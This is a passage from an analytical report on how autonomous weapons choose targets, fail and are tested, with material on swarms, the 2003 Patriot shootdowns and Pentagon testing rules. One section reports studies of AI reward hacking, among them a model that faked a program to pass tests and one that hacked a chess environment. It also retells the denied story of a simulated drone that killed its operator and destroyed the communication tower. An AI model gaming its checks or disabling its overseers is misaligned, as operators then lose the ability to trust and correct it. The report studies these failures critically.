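The software picks A if the penalty is below 5.2, picks B if it is between 5.2 and 114, and aborts if it is above 114. The top row is the same value-times-confidence ranking that earlier put a doubtful missile launcher ahead of an army truck.

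No sensor can measure the right penalty. Setting it at 20 means judging that one wrong attack is as bad as two successful attacks on A are good. Someone makes that value judgment before launch, possibly a general, a lawyer or a programmer choosing a default value. People disagree about whether any such number could express the legal test of proportionality, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage.

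A penalty also sets a confidence threshold indirectly. Attacking is better than aborting only if *p* exceeds *L*/(*v* + *L*). For target B, this threshold is 77% at a penalty of 20 and 97% at a penalty of 200. The War Zone expects users of the same drone to choose very different settings. An army in a desperate war might accept weak matches to attack more often, while one under pressure to protect civilians might demand near certainty.

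The software's choice also depends on the other numbers, including the score of zero that someone chose for aborting. If the drone can't be recovered, a designer might score aborting at −5 to reflect the wasted aircraft. At a penalty of 200, attacking B scores −4.3, so the software would now attack B, even though the penalty for a wrong target and the chance of hitting one haven't changed.

The list of actions can also be too short. The software can't choose to take a second look at B from another angle unless someone has put that on the list. A second look might raise the chance that B is genuine to 99%, and attacking it would then be worth about 3.9 points even at a penalty of 200.

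### Penalties and hard constraints

A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for attacking the wrong target. If a command post is worth 500 points, a mistaken attack loses 200, and the target has a 30% chance of being a command post, the expected score for attacking is (0.3 × 500) − (0.7 × 200) = 10. Because that score is positive, the software attacks even though the target is probably not a command post.

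A hard constraint prevents this by removing an action before the software scores its options, so the software cannot choose it, however large the reward. For example, a rule might forbid attacks below 95% confidence or outside a certain area on the map (a geofence).

But software has to be able to measure the limit, as with the safety rules that the test pilot school tried out on the X-62A, so designers have to replace "never attack civilians" with a rule about confidence scores or locations. A rule against attacks within 300 metres of a hospital requires the hospital to be on the map and the drone to know its own position. If the drone's estimate of its position is off by a kilometre, it could follow the rule according to that estimate and still hit the hospital.

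Rigid rules can also be too restrictive. In a town, a 300-metre limit around every hospital, school and clinic might rule out nearly every attack, and commanders would then want to reduce the distance. Designers can combine the two methods, using constraints to define what the weapon must never do and penalties to choose among the remaining options, which must always include aborting.

### When software meets the goal but defeats its purpose

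Suppose a drone's score counts the tanks it hits, as judged by its own image classifier. A burnt-out tank may keep its shape, so the classifier could still count it as a tank, and it is easier to hit because it doesn't move, hide or shoot back. Software that maximises this score could use its munitions on wrecks, which would do the enemy no damage, even with every part of the software working as designed.

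AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as taking undesired actions that score highly under the model's evaluation function.

*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, documents a clear case of a model satisfying tests without completing the task they were meant to check. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had to build SQLite, a common database program, from its source code, and automatic tests would check the result. When the model couldn't build it, it read the test file and made a fake program that returned the expected answers to the queries in the tests. It also generated dummy files to satisfy another check.

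Other experiments have found similar behavior. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model, facing a stronger chess opponent, hacked the game environment in 88% of runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that every leading model tested exploited its specifications. In four pairs of open-source models, using reinforcement learning to train reasoning raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%.

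These studies tested language models on computers, where the models could read and rewrite files. A drone that can only choose from a short list of attacks has far fewer ways to cheat. The studies are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to write a goal than of how often a munition would exploit a flaw in one. Testing the munition may not settle that question either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran models through 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

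Setting the software's goal is harder when the commander states it in words instead of numbers. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a software programme with a prize competition worth up to $100 million, is meant to let one operator direct many different uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, said commanders should be able to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want "through plain language". Suppose a commander says, "Stop the convoy, but be careful near the village." The software would have to turn "careful" into a number, such as a penalty or a distance, and the commander may never see it.

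### The drone said to have killed its operator

The most famous example of a badly written military goal is a simulation that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* reproduces the society's account of his talk. In the scenario, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the human sometimes said no. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. Trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

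The story spread around the world in early June. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke", and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Ann Stefanek, the service's spokesperson, also denied that any such test had taken place and said his comments were probably "taken out of context", according to Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. Her explanation doesn't quite match his. Full Fact (2023), in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, couldn't verify every simulation the Air Force might have run, but found no evidence for the original story and no details of where the thought experiment came from.

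So the story is not evidence of what any drone has done, but it can illustrate how a score goes wrong. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys scores 60 points. If it treats silence as permission, it can score 100 by killing the operator. A 30-point penalty for killing the operator still leaves 70, more than the 60 for obeying. A 50-point penalty leaves only 50, but it doesn't apply to destroying the tower, which still scores 100.

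Much depends on what happens when the operator doesn't answer. If the weapon physically can't fire without the operator's approval, it gains nothing by cutting off the operator. If it earns points only for sites the operator approved, it also gains nothing by destroying the tower. But training with that score could favour software that shows the operator doubtful sites from whichever angle wins approval.

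The drone in the story would also need the unusual freedom to attack its operator and the tower, and its software would have to try this in training to discover that doing so raised its score. The War Zone asked why the drone would merely "lose points" for attacking its own side when a geofence could have ruled that out. This is a good objection to the imaginary design, but it is less reassuring about real ones because designers can rule out only the dangers they have thought of.

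### How several drones divide the work

When drones operate as a group, the software also has to decide which drone does what. The simplest method is a queue. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has had a version of this for more than 20 years. When a crew fires several at once, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on.

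A queue can waste drones that are in the wrong place. Suppose the software scores each pairing by the target's value and the drone's chance of reaching it:

| | Radar | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Drone 2 | 8 | 3 |

If drone 1 takes the radar, its own best target, drone 2 has to take the truck and the total is 12. If they swap, the total is 16. To find the better division, the software has to compare options for the whole group, which requires information about every drone. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) describes Ukrainian software that compares drones by location, payload and chance of survival.

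One computer can divide the targets among the drones, or each drone can work out the division from shared messages. A central computer is easier to supervise, but the group depends on its links to that computer. Drones that share the work can carry on after losing one of the group. Auterion's swarm software, Nemyx, whose live-fire test in Florida is described above, automatically gives a lost drone's target to another drone, according to The Straits Times. But if messages go missing, two drones may calculate different divisions and both attack the same truck, leaving the radar alone.

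### What groups of drones did in 2025 and 2026

The best-described swarms are much smaller than the hundreds of aircraft the word suggests. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that people often discuss swarming with little understanding of what is possible today. It treats a swarm as software and hardware that let one operator control several machines.

The Ukrainian company Swarmer supplied the software for the most widely reported combat use. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times in a year, mostly with three drones and at most with eight. Tests had involved up to 25 drones. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) reports the company's claim that the drones can work out the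 order of attack themselves and adjust if a battery runs low.

That headline goes further than the company's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, who said, "You set the target and the drones do the rest." The Straits Times describes a similar arrangement in which the operator uses one scout drone to find a target and two bombers engage it automatically. According to these accounts, the software chose the order and timing of the attack after a person had picked the target.

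Swarmer's totals are harder to interpret. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the software, and that it had cut a drone crew from nine people to three. A year later Fink and Westlake, who help develop it, reported more than 100,000 missions. Both totals come from people with a commercial interest in the software, and neither shows how many missions involved a coordinated group.

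In other drone groups, the software decides even less. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, gets drones to an area and keeps them circling until the operator identifies targets and sends the drones against them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes groups that carry cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The operator flies each drone by hand in the final minutes.

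Western trials have been about the same size. The British defence laboratory Dstl reports eight weeks of experiments with eight drones that soldiers command as a group, and gives surveillance as an example of their use. Drones in the Salisbury Plain exercise were said to be "autonomously picking out targets". Mediafax's *Noul război* reports that up to six of them scanned assigned areas and sent pictures to the user, which makes the milder reading of that phrase more likely. Mediafax also reports a September test of defensive drones. Lockheed Martin says the formation kept working after some aircraft temporarily lost their connection.

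Some Ukrainian analysts told The Straits Times that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mostly because the mesh radio networks that share their data are hard to scale up. Russian commentators described Ukrainian attacks with 300 to 400 drones in March 2026, but the number of drones doesn't show that they were coordinating.

### How one error spreads through a group

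Russia's V2U attack drones choose targets in a set order, with coloured wings marking each drone's place. In The Straits Times' account, a red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may also move up a place, and the drones behind it then move up too. A patch of smoke that blocks one drone's view could therefore send several drones to the wrong targets.

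An error in shared data can affect every drone at once. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, describes a civilian example at a light show with 500 small drones in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024. The drones had not received the file with their final flight paths, and the whole show was rotated by 7°. A drone 100 metres from the centre would be about 12 metres out of position. Drones collided and fell, and one seriously injured a child.

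The show had a hard constraint, a digital fence, but the same rotation put the fence too close to the audience. The crew had also set the fence at 5 metres when the company's standard was 1 metre. After the collisions, the pilot judged it safest to let the remaining drones finish, partly because of the steps needed to pause the show and recover them. These drones weren't choosing anything, so the accident is evidence about shared inputs and the difficulty of stopping a group, not about target selection.

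When drones share a source of error, a wrong attack is less likely, but many wrong attacks at once are more likely. Suppose ten drones each attack one object, and each identification has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance of at least one wrong attack, but almost no chance that all ten are wrong. If all ten drones rely on the same map or classification, so that their identifications are either all right or all wrong, there is a 95% chance of no wrong attacks and a 5% chance of ten.

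The expected number of wrong attacks is 0.5 in both cases, so a score that applies a fixed penalty for each wrong target rates the two groups as equally good. Many people would consider ten wrong attacks in one village much worse than ten spread over a year, and the designers would have to add that preference to the score separately. Automatic replacement makes the problem worse, because the software sends another drone if one crashes on its way to a false target.

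### Speed and consistency

The best argument for letting software choose is that people choose badly under pressure. An operator who has been awake for 20 hours may fix on the first vehicle that looks right, or fire out of anger after losing a friend. Software can compare every option on the same scale in well under a second, and it applies the same penalty at any hour.

Planning software has worked faster than people in US Air Force experiments. In one called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But not all of the AI plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. He said this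 was because developers had two weeks to build the tools, too little time to include every factor.

The next experiment went better. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the plans from the best tools were viable, against 48% of the human plans, which typically took about 19 minutes. These are the Air Force's own figures, and they compare the best software with typical human performance. The simulation didn't fully include weather, the kind of factor that Claude had said the earlier tools mishandled. People also reviewed the plans, which wouldn't happen with a munition operating on its own.

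The results show that software can beat staff officers at combining many known factors, but they are much weaker evidence about choices in which the factors are doubtful. In the example of targets A and B, suppose that the confidence figures of 70% and 95% came from tests with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, but the drone is now over the district where civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1. The true chance that B is military is about 28%, and for A it is under 5%. At a penalty of 20, attacking B is worth about −12.7 and attacking A about −18.6, so the drone should abort. The software still calculates 4.7 for B and attacks, and it would repeat the mistake on every flight with the same readings.

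A human operator could easily make the same mistake, and people are often poor at allowing for rare events. But an operator might also notice that it is market day or remember that the army left last night, facts that the formula does not include. Fink and Westlake, who have an interest in promoting autonomy, warn that it "does not compensate for unreliable information".

Deciding quickly is most useful when there is little time and the inputs are good, as with the Phalanx. A drone that can circle a village for half an hour gains little from deciding in a second.

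## How these systems fail and how they are tested

An automated weapon can fail because a part breaks, or even when every part works as designed. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) counts both as failures. Its definition covers coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The Directive is mainly meant to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The aim is to keep this risk at an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job.

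### Faults, surprises and tricks

Some software faults show up only after a system has run for a long time. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Government auditors traced the failure to software. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and the binary number it used for a tenth was too small by about a ten-millionth of a second. A test lasting an afternoon would have shown almost no error, but after 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the clock was a third of a second off. A Scud covers more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

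Ding (2024) uses the Dhahran case in *Machine Failing* to argue that accidents often begin with how armies buy software. If soldiers don't try a system until the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and they then expose unknown weaknesses when they use it in the field.

A system can also fail in conditions its designers didn't have in mind. Hawley (2017) worked with the Patriot as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, he writes that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the rules behind its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley calls the rules "brittle", meaning they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely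 on it after the 1991 Gulf War. A drone's trained model has the same weakness when the scenes below the drone no longer resemble the model's training images.

An enemy can deliberately create conditions in which these systems fail. During the Kosovo war of 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks, and NATO later acknowledged that its pilots had hit some of them, so deception is a problem for people as well as software.

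Evidence is thinnest on how opposing automated systems react to each other. No well-documented public case involves two autonomous weapons triggering each other. The closest incident happened in Iraq in 2003, when an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it (FlightGlobal, 2004). It is only a partial precedent, because both were on the same side and a pilot was flying the F-16.

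Opposing autonomous systems could start an attack that no commander on either side ordered. For example, one army's air-defence software might point its targeting radar at any unidentified aircraft that comes close, while the other army's drones attack any radar that targets them. Each rule is defensive and could pass every test its owner runs, but when the two systems meet, the radar targets the drones and the drones attack it. Neither army can test for this properly, because neither has a copy of the other's software.

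### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The unusually detailed inquiries that followed describe several of these causes acting together.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found a long chain of contributing factors:

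- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal. Aircraft carry equipment called identification friend or foe (IFF) that replies to such signals automatically. The Tornado's had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have shown a warning.
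- The battery could also have asked for a simpler, unencrypted reply, but it had not loaded the codes.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, but the word there means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves, following their rules of engagement.

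American investigators gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had acted within the rules. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the inquiry to Parliament, said there was no single cause. The British explanation is more convincing because the lack of an IFF signal only left the aircraft unidentified, and the broad criteria then led to its classification as a missile.

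The second shootdown came eleven days later, after commanders had begun keeping launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion command post ordered the launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

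Central Command gave a different account. It found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Navy jet for a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

The accounts disagree about whether the radar was tracking the jet or nothing at all, and about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley, who led the Army's later work on keeping Patriot crews alert, proposes a mechanism for the failure, while the official summary doesn't explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. Hawley's account is more useful to a designer, but the public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

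The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns and the incident in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that batteries, aircraft and ships did not share a common picture of the sky. It also judged the Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for this war, because it was suited to heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

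With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very reliable system would make mistakes. If each of those flights had come within view of each of the 60 or so Patriot units once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three shootdowns. The actual number of encounters is unknown, though the Board put the possible total in the millions.

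The Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends on whether it is measured per flight or per engagement. The system shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 friendly flights, but Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. A pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery needs the first rate, while an officer about to approve a launch needs something closer to the second. The automation that contributed to three deaths also protected troops from missiles. The Board counted eight of the nine missile interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

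### Trusting the machine too much

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation".

Hawley explains that a crew comes to trust a system, and stops checking it, after watching it get the answer right for weeks. Because the crew members rarely do the task themselves, they also lose the skill they would need to take over. When something goes wrong, they have to work out what is happening before they can decide whether to intervene. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), for example, the Army had trained Patriot officers for 12 years to concentrate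 on ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking friendly and enemy aircraft had withered.

Hawley says he warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, and that a member of the 2003 investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. He has an interest in telling that story, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

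The Army has since changed its training and encourages crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He also warns that crews can trust the system too little. A crew that checks every track during a mass missile attack will be overwhelmed, which is why the automatic mode exists.

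People disagree about what to fix. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to enemy tricks design problems rather than operator problems. Hawley thinks the technology may be the easiest part to fix and the human side the hardest. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats the Patriot as a case of organisational policy and procedure, and compares the Army's approach with the Navy's use of the Aegis combat system. The second shootdown largely supports ARI's view. Better training might have reminded the officer which mode the batteries were in, but the system was designed so that an order to get ready could cause them to fire.

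This research is about crews who supervise a machine. Wood and colleagues caution that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and no crew supervises a munition that has no communications link. A commander can still trust such a munition too much before launch, when deciding to send it over a town after seeing it work in an open field.

### One mistake in every copy

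If a frozen model mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher, every drone with the same model will make that mistake when given the same picture. A human drone pilot usually makes such a mistake alone, because other pilots have different eyesight, experience and habits, and may well get it right.

As with the ten drones that relied on one map, the errors bunch together even if the average number is no higher. Suppose *n* drones each make one attack, each attack has a probability *p* of being wrong, and ρ is the correlation between any two drones' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always wrong together). The average number of wrong attacks is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far results spread around that average, is

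*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 drones have a 1% error rate, they make 10 wrong attacks on average. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation is about 3, so a day with 20 wrong attacks would be very unusual. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 32, and days with far more than 10 wrong attacks become a normal risk.

A second system, like a second look by the same detector, is a weaker check when its errors are correlated with the first's. In Central Command's version of the F/A-18 shootdown, operators treated a second battery's report as confirmation. But two batteries with the same type of radar and similar software can easily be wrong for the same reason.

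A large advantage of identical software is that once developers understand a mistake, they can correct it in every copy with one update, while an army has to retrain its pilots one by one. Human errors can also be widespread. The Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the system, so different crews were prone to the same mistake.

### People make mistakes too

Human operators have killed large numbers of people by misidentifying aircraft. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the role of human operators in this case and in the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014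 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons on the grounds that machines make errors has to explain why human errors like these are preferable.

No available comparison of error rates shows whether crews distinguish friends from enemies more reliably with automation or without it. The published findings on the Patriot don't include an error rate for crews doing the same job without automation. The Air Force experiments in which software produced more workable battle plans than staff officers tested planning, not identification. Well-known accidents can't provide the comparison either, because inquiries don't cover the thousands of times an operator correctly decided not to fire.

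A fair test would show the same scenes to people, to software and to people using the software, with the same time to decide and a realistic share of civilian traffic. If people attacked the wrong target in 2% of cases and software did so in 1%, the test would need roughly 2,300 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test. Even then, the result would apply only to scenes like those in the trial, and the overall error rate would not show whether the software's errors were all of one kind.

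### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a munition has an unknown probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound by asking how large *p* could be before a clean record became a less than 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large

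| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that it is. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. A single success, such as the ALMA drone's attack in Sweden, is consistent with almost any failure rate.

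To reduce the bound by a factor of ten, an army needs ten times as many trials, at ten times the cost. If each live trial used up a $50,000 munition, 3,000 trials would cost $150 million. Simulated trials are much cheaper but predict failure rates less reliably, as the Delft racing team found with crashes.

Trials also have to be independent, and test flights often aren't. Suppose a team makes its 300 flights over the same field, 30 on each of ten days. Flights on the same day share the weather, the light and the parked vehicles. If the correlation between same-day results is 0.1, the 300 flights provide only about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 4%.

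The most doubtful assumption is that trials resemble combat. Suppose a model always fails on one unusual kind of scene, which makes up one in 1,000 scenes on a test range. There is a 74% chance that 300 trials will never include it. If the trials miss it, the testers will report a failure rate below 1%, which would be correct for their range but might not hold in combat.

An enemy who discovers an unusual scene that makes the weapon fail has every reason to reproduce it. If the enemy does so in half of all attacks, the weapon will fail at least half the time, even though its software hasn't changed. A run of successful flights in varied weather is therefore reasonable evidence of how the next flight in that climate will go, but much weaker evidence of how the weapon will perform against an enemy who is studying the wreckage.

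Testers can hire people to play the enemy and try to fool the weapon. This finds failures that random trials would miss, but it doesn't produce an upper bound like those in the table, because the real enemy may be more inventive than the people playing it.

### Evidence that expires

The 300 trials tested one particular set of parameters. Retraining changes those parameters, so the old results no longer give a bound on the model's failure rate. They are still weak evidence that the new version is good, because a small update to a good model often produces another good one. Putting a number on the new version's reliability requires new trials.

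If an army retrains its model every month and tests each version in 300 trials without a failure, it will have 3,600 consecutive successes after a year. Had one unchanged model achieved this, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.08%. Because the model changed each month, the army knows only that the current version's failure rate is probably below 1%, the same bound it had after the first month. Running each new version on old recordings is a cheap way to catch abilities it has lost, but developers who use the same recordings every month may end up with a model that performs better on them than on new data.

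Opaque models are harder to test. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish models that are too large for anyone to check in practice from models that nobody can understand even in principle. They argue that nearly all software trained on large datasets is both. If developers retrain a model every few weeks or months, they may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

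Opacity also makes it difficult to restrict a weapon to situations it can handle. Wood and Rebera imagine software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who checks the video sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, its users may not know it can make this mistake, and so have no reason to add a rule against it.

Wood and Rebera propose relying on the practical judgment, character and intuition of the people who decide when to use these systems. They argue that a well-trained soldier can use a system responsibly without understanding it completely. This seems partly right, since an experienced officer might refuse to launch for reasons that no checklist contains. But people develop intuition about a machine by seeing its successes and failures. Hawley makes the same point about trust, which he says crews must build through experience in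 each kind of situation. Soldiers who use one-way drones rarely learn which attacks were wrong, and what they do learn may no longer apply after the next update.

### The testing rules in Directive 3000.09

The Directive requires two kinds of check. Verification asks whether a system matches its specification, and validation asks whether it does what its users need. Both apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a drone with simple target lock is covered too. The main clauses require:

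- realistic tests during development and in operational conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures";
- analysis of emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated;
- repeated cybersecurity testing;
- for weapons that use AI, tests of whether the AI is robust and whether developers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any change to it must go through "appropriate" testing to make sure the change has not weakened critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation where they can. They must also look for new operating states (conditions the system can be in).

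A small drone might have five states: travelling, searching, following a target, attacking and aborting. The Directive also refers to a state transition matrix, a table of which states can lead to which others. Suppose the drone originally always aborts if it loses its link while travelling, and an update lets it start searching instead. The update adds no new states, but the new transition could turn a harmless crash into an attack. The Directive says changes to this table "may require" fresh operational testing of the whole system. New or revised states need additional tests, as directed by the Pentagon's head of operational testing.

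An update like this could also require new approval from senior officials. A drone that previously attacked only vehicles an operator picked out could now choose a vehicle of a certain type by itself. Under the Directive's glossary, a type of target does not count as a "specific target group", so the drone would no longer be semi-autonomous. Even a weapon that senior officials have already approved needs another review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

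These rules are sensible. Testing has to continue once a weapon is in use, so the armed service that owns it must monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings call for more tests. But the Directive sets no number of trials and no maximum failure rate, so a phrase such as "sufficient confidence" could mean 30 trials or 3,000. It leaves senior officials to develop minimum standards of risk and reliability.

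The Directive also calls for weapons that can be reprogrammed quickly, so that developers can correct dangerous behaviour, and for testing after every change. These requirements conflict, and an army whose enemy adapts quickly would have to choose between an outdated model and a poorly tested one. The word "appropriate" leaves room for using the poorly tested one.

ARI proposes adding a certification step before the Pentagon awards a contract. Companies would have to disclose their design choices, and the military and Congress would have evidence of where a weapon can be trusted and how it is most likely to fail. The timing makes sense because the Pentagon has the most influence over a company before paying it. Hawley complains that most serious evaluation happens when development is nearly complete and little time or money is left for redesign. Certification would still need a pass mark,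 though, and a certificate for one version of a model, like any other test result, might not hold after retraining.

### Limits, monitors and safe defaults

Since tests can't cover every situation, designers can restrict a weapon to situations that the tests did cover. They might limit its use to daylight, visibility of at least two kilometres, a certain area and flights of no more than 20 minutes. The test results apply only to those conditions.

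While the link works, an operator can notice when the conditions no longer hold. Once the link is lost, the drone has to detect this with its own sensors. A clock can check the time, and a light sensor can check for daylight. Checking that the drone is still in the permitted area is harder if jamming has blocked satellite navigation, and some conditions can't be checked by any sensor. For example, a commander could reasonably set the condition "only while the village is empty", but the drone couldn't tell if the villagers had returned.

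A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the main software during the mission and can override it. It might stop an attack when two sensors give conflicting positions for the drone, or when the camera images differ greatly from the training images. A simple monitor is easier to test than the model it checks, but it also makes mistakes.

Suppose the main software would make 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on the wrong target. A monitor that catches 80% of wrong attacks and wrongly stops 5% of correct ones would reduce the wrong attacks to four, but it would also stop 49 correct ones. In most places, that trade would be worth making. But if the monitor uses the same camera and was trained on the same images, it may be fooled whenever the main software is. If it catches only 20% of the errors, 16 wrong attacks remain. With a working communication link, the monitor could pass doubtful cases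 to a person.

A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Tornado's IFF equipment was in effect a safety check on the Patriot, and it probably failed without a cockpit warning. The Royal Air Force's commander later recommended a warning for every type of failure and a test of the equipment after each take-off. A munition with no communications link can test its own monitor in flight, but it can't report the result.

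When a monitor detects a problem, the weapon needs a safe default. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the Directive requires it to end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. Without a communications link, it can only end the attack, and an armed drone over a town may have no harmless place to come down.

The standby order of 2003 was also a safe default, but it worked only as long as everyone remembered that the batteries were still in automatic mode. A munition's default settings can fail in the same way if a planner changes one before launch without knowing what it prevented. After the link is lost, nobody can change the setting again.

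## Keeping human control when no one can intervene

Wood and Rebera point out that when a weapon built to work without a link is out of its operator's communication range, there may be no one who can halt a mistaken attack. Armies and diplomats often promise that a person will be able to stop an autonomous weapon if something goes wrong, but nobody can keep that promise for a weapon of this kind. Human control then depends on what people decided before the link dropped.

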